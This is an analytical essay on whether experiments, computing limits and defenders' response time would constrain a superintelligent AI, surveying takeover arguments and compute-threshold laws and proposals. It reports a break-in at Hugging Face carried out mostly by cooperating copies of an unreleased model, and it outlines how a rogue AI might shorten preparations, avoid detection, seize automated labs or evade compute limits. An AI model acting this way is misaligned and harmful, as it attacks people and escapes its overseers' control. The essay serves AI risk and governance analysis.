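Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks the weak point of Yudkowsky and Soares's case is how it treats the physical world. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of their book, he takes the prospect of superhuman AI seriously but doubts that it would gain overwhelming power. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to learn how to design new life forms. Lee finds this hard to reconcile with their argument that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the theory of evolution. He argues that if some systems are that unpredictable, organisms, wars and elections probably are too, so even a superintelligence would have to experiment.

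The two claims are less contradictory than Lee suggests. Predicting where evolution will end up means following millions of years of accidents, whereas a designer can start from an existing organism and change one thing at a time. But the designer may have to test each change, which means waiting for the organism to grow.

Lee gave a simpler example in replies to readers of an earlier article. A million AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could design a rocket much faster than a team of people, but somebody would still have to build and test it. When a reader suggested simulating the launch, Lee answered that no computer will ever simulate a rocket atom by atom, so engineers have to simplify, and they need a physical test to find out whether they did it correctly. A supplier might also send a part that doesn't match its specification.

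As one reader objected, engineers put up new kinds of skyscraper without watching prototypes fall down first. They can do this because they have measured steel and concrete for more than a century and add generous safety margins. The designer of a machine unlike anything people have built has neither advantage. It is harder to answer the reader's other point, that an AI can run tests and still stay ahead of its opponents if it runs few enough of them, quickly enough.

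Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, extends the objection from engineering to society. It compares AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which improved through a similar cycle of practice and feedback but took over two decades. Because a car's mistakes can kill people, developers could let the cars practise only a little more widely each time. Organisations also hold a lot of knowledge that nobody has written down. Some knowledge, such as whether a drug or an economic policy works, comes only from experiments on people, which societies rightly limit.

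Much of this delay exists because people are careful. An AI that wanted to do harm wouldn't wait for a regulator's approval or worry about injuring its test subjects. But it would still need its plan to work, and it couldn't rehearse a real attack many times without somebody noticing.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and that this gives society many chances to intervene. The break-in at Hugging Face, carried out mostly by copies of an unreleased model, is a counterexample unless running a test counts as deployment.

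Some critics think the delay starts earlier, because an AI has to learn before it can act. In *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk published on Idle Words, the speaker doubted that an electronic mind could skip the years of schooling and conversation that a person needs. Language models have since learned an enormous amount from existing text in a few months, and every copy of a model starts with that knowledge.

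*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives a better version of this objection. Reed thinks an AI can't become good at most tasks without practising them, and that the records it would need to practise on mostly don't exist. People have written a great deal about negotiating or running a company, but they have rarely recorded each step. Reed compares learning from such writing to learning chess from commentary instead of from games. He doubts that an AI could simulate the missing practice, because it wouldn't know how real customers, voters or enemies would react. He expects that an AI that improved itself in isolation and then broke out would quickly fail.

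Reed makes an exception for programming, where the text is the work itself. Breaking into computers is mostly similar work, so his argument gives little reassurance about cyberattacks. But it is a good reason to doubt that an AI with superhuman hacking skills would be equally good at everything else a takeover requires.

### What computers can't calculate

How many experiments an AI could replace with calculation depends on how quickly the amount of computation needed rises with the size of the problem. For example, a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons can't have, determines the colour of an LED and is essential to how transistors work. Physicists know the equation that determines the band gap, Schrödinger's equation, but they can't solve it exactly for ordinary materials.

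An exact solution has a value for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. If a computer divides space into ten points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, and each additional electron multiplies the number of arrangements by 1,000. A computer with a thousand times as much memory could therefore handle only one more electron. The 28 electrons in one pair of sodium and chlorine atoms, the basic unit of table salt, have 10^84 possible arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

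Physicists use approximations instead. The table compares a fast one, LDA, with a more accurate one, GW, on a machine that takes a minute to apply LDA to 100 electrons.

| Electrons | Fast method (LDA) | More accurate method (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The fast method of calculating a material's band gap is often wrong by a factor of two or more. The accurate method is much closer, but has still missed by 7 to 11 per cent for materials as simple as diamond, calcium oxide and zinc oxide. The computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, so a thousand times as many chips could handle a piece of material only 5.6 times as large in the same time, even if the work divided perfectly among them. Making the material and measuring it can be quicker.

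These are the limits of known methods, and a superintelligence might find better ones. Calculating a protein's shape exactly also looked hopeless, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts many shapes accurately without solving the underlying equations. AlphaFold learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring, though, and nobody has such measurements for a molecular machine that has never existed. Quantum computers may eventually solve some of these equations directly.

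Other facts cannot be worked out because the AI has no evidence about them. An AI that chats with an employee for a week and then gets one guess at the employee's password can do far better than chance by working out the person's language, age and habits. But if the password is the name of a childhood cat, and a stranger named the cat, the conversation probably won't help. The AI would do better to look for a way around the password.

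### Ways round an experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the wider objection in much the same way. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online material for their book, they accept that the bottleneck is real. They compare it to a shopping trip, where a faster car shortens the drive but not the time spent choosing groceries. However, they expect a fast mind to use the waiting time to find ways to shorten the wait. In the year-long project above, an AI working at 10,000 times human speed could do a thousand years of human thinking during the 36.5 days of waiting.

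Some of the methods they suggest involve working in parallel. An AI could run many quick, unreliable tests at once instead of one slow, reliable test. It could also combine several tests in one experiment and separate the results afterwards. Suppose one of 1,000 samples contains a certain substance. Instead of testing each sample separately, a laboratory could number the samples in binary and prepare ten mixtures, one for each binary digit. Each mixture would contain every sample whose number has a 1 in that position, so the ten results together would give the number of the right sample. This takes 99 per cent fewer tests, but the laboratory still has to wait as long as one test takes.

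Running tests in parallel saves less time when each test depends on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a design involves five choices with ten options each, and every test takes a week. If the AI can check the choices one at a time, it needs ten tests a week for five weeks, or 50 in total. To finish in one week, it would have to build and test all 100,000 combinations. That would save four weeks but require 2,000 times as much laboratory work. More chips wouldn't help with that work, which would be expensive and hard to hide.

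Yudkowsky and Soares's other suggestions assume that the AI already knows a good deal. Thinking harder can replace a test only if existing observations contain the answer. They cite Einstein, whose general theory of relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already recorded. The theory was therefore convincing before astronomers tested it on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919. But biologists study systems more complicated than the motion of planets, which follow a few simple laws and which astronomers had observed for centuries.

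An AI might also find a faster test, but it would usually have to run the slow one at least once to check that the two agree. It might build faster equipment, such as cells that respond to its signals so that it doesn't have to wait for laboratory staff, but it would first have to develop those cells with the slow equipment.

A superintelligent AI might even skip testing and build something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the engineers who built the first GPS satellites did this by including one clock setting that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. They had only two possibilities to cover, and one of them was correct. A device with five unknown features and ten guesses for each would have to work in 100,000 different cases, and it would fail if the truth wasn't among them.

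Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which researchers expected to take 15 years and finished in 13, only about 15 per cent faster than planned. They mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment, but they had needed 11 years to get to that point.

Together, these methods could plausibly shorten years of delay to months. They are much less likely to shorten it to a week, because several need laboratories and materials that the AI would have to obtain first, and others depend on a lucky guess.

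### Diminishing returns to intelligence

Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses the economic idea of marginal returns to think about these limits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The marginal return to labour or land is how much more a business produces if it adds one more worker or field. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. Amodei suggests asking in the same way how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

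He lists five things that can hold back a very intelligent system:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. If small errors double every day, measuring the starting point 1,000 times more precisely extends a forecast by only ten days.
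- People impose limits, through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws set limits that nobody can break, such as the speed of light.

Legal limits wouldn't restrain a hostile AI, as Amodei acknowledges, but the other four would. He thinks intelligence can get around many obstacles in the long run, for example by inventing an experiment in a dish that replaces one on live animals. An AI trying to do damage within days wouldn't have time for that unless it had made the invention beforehand.

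Amodei rejects both the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that these limits would leave it adding very little. He believes that enough talented researchers could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took about 25 years to see how to use it, apparently because they lacked ideas rather than experiments.

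Readers on the forum LessWrong who discussed the essay doubted that the limits would hold. One pointed out that AIs could put far more thought into a problem than all of civilisation has, and asked how anyone could be confident that they would find no way round it. Another thought humanoid robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold, because researchers would no longer have to work through people. A third criticised Amodei for describing a million AIs slightly smarter than the smartest humans, as if progress would stop there. Amodei had said in a footnote that AI would probably keep improving, but that factors other than intelligence would eventually limit its effect.

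He has kept to this view. In a 2026 interview with Ross Douthat, which a reader quoted in the online discussion *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses at some tasks, because "at some level you just have to interact with the world". He said chess and Go are different because a player can keep improving far beyond human level. But he added that an AI that didn't have to care about people could perhaps go to Mars and build its own society of automated factories. Part of the limit he has in mind is therefore how fast people can accept change, which a hostile AI would ignore.

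In his 2026 essay on AI's risks, Amodei imagined a country of 50 million geniuses who can take ten mental actions for every one of ours. He thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world". Its lack of bodies doesn't reassure him, because it could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, design new robots, or give instructions to people it had never met. So he expects great danger even though he believes in diminishing returns. But his scenario involves a lot of hardware. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply 15 workers per H100. At that rate, 50 million geniuses would need more than 3 million H100s, even if each genius did only one person's work.

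### What the defenders can do with the time

A delay, however long, protects people only if they notice the attacker's preparations and respond. Suppose defenders have a 2 per cent chance of noticing on each day. If the preparations take 100 days, the defenders have an 87 per cent chance of noticing before the attack. If the preparations take only ten days, the chance falls to 18 per cent. An AI that shortened its preparations by thinking faster would therefore also be harder to catch.

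Once an attack is visible, the damage depends on how fast it grows compared with how fast people respond. If the damage doubles every hour and the defenders need a day to act, it grows nearly 17-million-fold in that day, unless the attacker runs out of targets. If it doubles every week, it grows by about a tenth in that day. Malicious software can double faster than hourly, as the Slammer worm did, but things that somebody has to manufacture and deliver usually can't.

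Defenders also have computers, often far more than a rogue AI would. Lee compares people facing a rogue AI to a chess player facing a program that always beats them. The player can run a copy of the program, follow its advice, and then win about half the time. Lee expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly ahead of the smartest people, and rival companies to catch up within months. The rogue AI would then face people advised by the second-best AI. It would also start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, whereas chess players start equal.

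The Hugging Face break-in supports part of this, since the company used AI to investigate the attack. But Lee also expects that people could give other copies of a rogue AI different goals and use them for defence. In the Hugging Face attack, most of the agents were copies of one model, and they worked together. Copies that haven't been retrained may help the attacker, so a model from another developer would be safer to use for advice.

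Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Google has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program strange inputs until it breaks. They also think that superhuman speed rarely matters, and that where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people already build narrow automatic tools. After the flash crash, regulators added circuit breakers that pause trading automatically when prices move too far. Such a rule takes almost no computing and can work against an attacker of any intelligence, as long as the attacker can't disable it.

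Amdahl's law limits the defenders as well. Suppose a hospital group takes a week to deal with a flaw in its software, two days to understand it and five to approve, test and install the repair. An AI that understood the flaw instantly would save only the two days. Disconnecting the machines is much quicker, because nobody has to understand the attack first, but then the hospitals can't use them. An attacker can therefore cause some of the damage just by frightening people into switching off a payment system or a power station.

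*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that wouldn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. It also warns against slowing defensive AI while opponents speed up offensive AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with this, since they oppose restricting AI partly because defenders need it.

Speed helps an attacker most when many machines share a weakness and people can't easily undo the damage. It helps much less when the attacker has to keep using other people's accounts, laboratories or hardware, because the owners can cut off access at any point in a long series of steps. Waiting can then favour the defenders, who may use the time to patch their systems or get a better AI of their own.

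### Kinds of harm and what limits them

eurydicelives, a blogger, argues in *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence* that an AI would face much lower obstacles to writing and releasing destructive software than to making a dangerous virus or toxin. The blogger doubts that even ten more years of AI development would make biological weapons the better choice for an AI. The table extends this comparison to other kinds of harm. The judgements in it are rough, and a real attack might combine several rows.

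| Kind of harm | Main limit | What more computing would add |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading through a known flaw in common software | Access: how many machines still have the flaw | Very little |
| Finding new flaws in many different systems | Ability, then computing | A lot, because the search divides well |
| Breaking into many organisations that each need a different approach | Computing, and access to each network | More targets at once, but not a much faster attack on each |
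| Disrupting financial markets | Access to money and trading accounts | Very little |
| Damaging power or water supplies through their computers | Ability, and access to the controls | Some help in planning, less once the attack begins |
| Turning a population against its government | People's trust, and the time it takes to change minds | More messages, which people may ignore |
| Making new weapons, organisms or machines | Physical time, materials and laboratory access | Faster design, but the same wait for each test |
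| Taking and keeping control of a country | Physical time and access, as well as ability | Better planning and coordination, once the AI has people or machines to direct |

The harms that need the least computing and time mostly affect computers, and people have usually repaired such damage within days or weeks. Harm that people couldn't recover from would probably require building something, controlling people or machines for a long time, or preventing repairs. The evidence that an AI could cause rapid damage without vast computing power is therefore strongest for disruption and weakest for human extinction. A superintelligence might find a quick route to extinction that nobody has thought of, but the evidence from existing systems doesn't show that one exists.

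Physical delays may also shrink as people automate more work. Today, somebody who wants to misuse a laboratory usually has to persuade its staff. If robots run the laboratory and take their orders over the internet, breaking into the software might be enough. An attacker might take over automated factories and fleets of driverless vehicles in the same way, instead of spending years building them. Owners could keep some of the protection these delays now give them by requiring a person on site to approve unusual orders and fitting an off switch that doesn't depend on the network.

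## What the answer means for limits on computing power

Nobody can reliably predict what an AI will be able to do before it is trained, so governments that want to act early measure computing power instead. A rule based on chip counts or training FLOP protects people only to the extent that more computing power means more danger. If a very capable AI can run on a few servers, somebody could obey such a rule and still cause a catastrophe.

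### Thresholds in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s at full speed would reach in about four months. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that regulators can also classify a model by benchmarks and other indicators, so staying under 10^25 FLOP doesn't guarantee an exemption.

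California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 FLOP, and includes compute used for later adjustments to the model. Developers above the threshold must publish safety information about their models and report serious incidents, and those with revenue over $500 million a year have further duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Courts and regulators might treat training compute as a sign of how risky a model is even where no law sets a threshold, according to LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

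None of these laws caps the size of a training run. They use compute to decide which developers have to follow extra rules.

A fixed threshold catches more models every year. The first model known to have passed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 165 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028, enough to strain regulators. Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given ability, so a fixed threshold catches models that have become ordinary and misses small new ones as capable as the largest models of a few years earlier.

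### Eight chips

Yudkowsky and Soares want a much lower limit. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, on their book's website, they favour making it illegal for a person to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. Nine H100s cost at least $270,000 when they wrote. They don't claim to know that nine are dangerous, but they think nobody should try to find out exactly how large a data centre can safely be, because setting the limit too high would kill everyone, while setting it too low would hamper a few interesting projects.

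The proposal concerns specialised data-centre chips and sets the threshold at which monitoring would begin. Gaming PCs are well below that threshold, though people often misread the proposal as a ban on ordinary computers.

The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* proposes limits that would reach ordinary computers. It starts from the guess that a machine with 80 trillion FLOP/s, about as much as one high-end gaming card, could probably run a superintelligence if it had enough memory. People could also connect many small machines to make a large one, so the writer suggests a safety margin of at least a thousandfold. That would mean desktops substantially slower than a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. Anyone who takes Yudkowsky's guess about the 286 literally and wants to rely on hardware limits alone would need a rule like this.

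### The draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares's colleagues have worked out a similar proposal in detail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. Its main limits are:

- A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as much.
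- Approval and monitoring by inspectors for any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.
- A ban on using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Inspection of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which its owner would have to keep at a declared site.

Governments have not adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it doesn't exist. They describe the numbers as best guesses. They chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size, at a realistic speed, would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

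The draft's limit covers memory as well as computing power, so that people can't get round it by using many weaker chips. By the draft's measures, an RTX 4090 has about a third of an H100's computing power and slightly less than a third of its memory, so someone could own about 47 of these gaming cards and stay within the limit.

### What the proposals assume about algorithms

Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. To keep the same level of protection, inspectors would have to lower the limit on clusters at the same rate. The limit would fall from 16 H100s to less than one within three years, and to a single RTX 4090 after about three and a half. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

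Scher and colleagues want to ban research that would make AI more capable, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, because the chip limits would stop working without such a ban. A single invention can also use up years of the margin those limits provide at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A method unrelated to today's neural networks might need far less compute.

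The strongest supporters of limits on chips largely accept premise 1. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he didn't expect controls on supercomputers to prevent AI. He and Soares warn that even if nobody could build new language models, people could study the existing ones and use what they learned to invent more efficient algorithms. The research ban is meant to deal with this problem.

The research ban would be much harder to enforce than the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But the contestants who cut the time to train a GPT-2-level model 32-fold used eight H100s, the number that Yudkowsky and Soares would leave unmonitored. If AI agents become good at this research, governments will learn much less from counting human experts.

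### Why training FLOP is a poor measure of risk

The computer scientist Sara Hooker objects to compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Aya 23 8B, a language model that easily outperforms BLOOM, the model Petals ran, despite having less than 5 per cent as many parameters. On one public ranking, the best daily score among small models rose from 39 to 77 per cent in two years.

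These comparisons are better evidence about running a model than about training one. The number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs, but a developer can use a lot of compute to train a small model on a huge amount of text. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have taken just as much compute to train.

Her other objections concern training thresholds. Two models with the same FLOP count would fall under the same FLOP-based rule even if only one had received safety training. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One such model soon exceeded it by a factor of six, and Hooker saw no sign that the models near or above the threshold were clearly riskier than earlier ones. She also noted that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of the training material.

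Developers can also add abilities after the main training run, using little extra computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that adjusting a finished model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in its initial training. One per cent of the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1 is 4 × 10^22 FLOP, so even the draft treaty would allow this if an inspector approved it.

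Hooker suggests a threshold that moves each year to catch a fixed percentage of new models, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. The index would be harder to evade. The moving threshold would keep the number of covered models small, but it would measure how a model compares with other models rather than how dangerous it is. If last year's best models could shut down a power grid, they would be just as dangerous after the threshold had risen above them.

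### Capability bought while running

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, describes a more basic way round a limit on training. An operator can get better results from a finished model, without more training, by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. Ord suggests as a rule of thumb that using ten times as much compute to run a model improves results about as much as using five times as much to train it. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the European and Californian thresholds.

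Ord notes that many techniques reach a plateau, after which extra thinking adds nothing, and that a model at GPT-4's level probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times the normal amount. But the plateaus have been moving to higher amounts of compute. OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, and AISI found no plateau in its hacking tests within the budgets it tried.

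However, getting around a limit on training this way takes more chips. If each copy needs 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, or run the same number a hundred times more slowly. Ord says that stealing such a model is also worth less, because the thief still has to pay for the compute it uses to think. So an operator who avoids the limit on training may still be constrained by a limit on chips.

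A shortage of chips won't stop somebody who needs the extra thinking only once or twice. Ord expects the threat to appear first when someone uses a huge amount of compute on a few important tasks. One such task is finding a flaw in widely used software, which an attacker has to do only once.

Ord also points out that the European duties apply only when a company deploys its model. A company could use heavy reasoning to train better and better models internally without outsiders knowing how capable they had become. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of a model OpenAI had no plans to release.

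### The defence of thresholds

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as one tool among many, without claiming that compute measures danger precisely. They want regulators to test what models can do as well. On this view, compute is a first filter for choosing the few models to examine, and regulators can apply it before a model is trained. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that, although small models sometimes beat larger ones, the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

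The critics' examples don't refute this, because a new ability can appear first in the largest models and spread to smaller ones later. If downloadable models stay four to seven months behind, as AISI estimated for hacking, a regulator who found a dangerous ability in a new model would have perhaps half a year to prepare.

Chips are also easier to track than software. About 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so a system for checking them needs the cooperation of only a few companies. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think it may be quite difficult to find fewer than 100. Inspectors might therefore find a human-level mind if it needs about 1,000 chips,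 as Cannell thinks, but not if it can run on one gaming card, as Byrnes thinks.

A lower limit on computing power affects more people. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable* concludes that there is probably no technical way to detect only the dangerous uses of chips while protecting everyone else's privacy. Its writer, who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for one. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends chip tracking under a proposed deal between the United States and China, in which each side would know where the other's chips were and so wouldn't have to trust it. Both can be right, because tracking large data centres affects a few companies, while tracking gaming cards would affect millions of people.

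The philosopher William MacAskill supports monitoring compute but doubts that a halt is wise. In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which a commenter quotes under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he warned that stopping the leading companies could let others catch up, leaving more competitors if development resumed. In his own comment there, he leaned slightly towards faster progress now, while chips are scarce, because the scarcity would limit a software-only intelligence explosion. If factories kept making chips during a ten-year halt, anyone who broke the agreement would have far more hardware to use, a problem known as hardware overhang. The draft treaty partly deals with this by letting its governing council cap annual chip production.

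### What each rule leaves free

The table compares the main rules by the kind of computing they restrict. One of them, proposed in the physicist Anthony Aguirre's Keep the Future Human, would require owners of fast-connected clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, to get regular permission to keep computing.

| Rule or proposal | Creating the system | Running one copy | Running many copies |
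|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | Duties, but no cap | No limit | No limit |
| California, 10^26 FLOP | Duties, but no cap | No limit | No limit |
| Keep the Future Human, 10^18 FLOP/s | Permission needed on large clusters | No limit on a small cluster | Permission needed on large clusters |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, eight H100s | Monitoring above eight chips, and a research ban | No limit if the model fits on eight chips | Monitoring above eight chips |
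| Scher and colleagues, 16 H100-equivalents | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, and a research ban | No limit if the model fits on 16 chips | Inspection above 16 chips |

None of these rules restricts the computing needed for the harmful act itself. No limit on chips could, because a harmful program can be very small, as the 376-byte Slammer worm was.

Even the strictest proposed limits would allow a lot of AI work. The trillion-parameter model that needs seven H100s fits under the eight-chip limit. At the rate Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, 16 H100s could do the work of about 240 people, although the estimate ranges from about a dozen to 10,000. They would also produce around 600 million tokens a day, enough for about 20 attempts at the simulated attack if each used 30 million tokens, the level below which no model in AISI's tests completed it.

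Someone could also put 16 chips in each of several buildings. The draft treaty forbids combining them to do one job, but copies of a model that work separately barely need to communicate, so inspectors would have little to detect.

Scher and colleagues recognise that an already trained model can be dangerous, so they want to stop training before any model can cause a catastrophe. Otherwise, governments would also have to control how people run models, which would be more invasive. But by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and many were free to download. The draft treaty doesn't try to stop people from using these models. If one of them is already dangerous, or becomes so when it runs for longer or with better tools, limits on training won't stop people from using it.

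Some researchers therefore want rules for running models as well. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats training thresholds as a useful first screen and sorts the possible additions into monitoring, verification and enforcement. It says engineers and policy researchers have mostly worked on these separately, so many proposed duties lack a mechanism for carrying them out. The rules could start with companies that rent out chips. The UN paper points out that airlines already check passenger lists and banks check customers' identities. Similar checks would make it harder for an AI, or a person using one, to rent thousands of chips under a false name, but they wouldn't stop an attacker who owned the chips or had broken into somebody else's.
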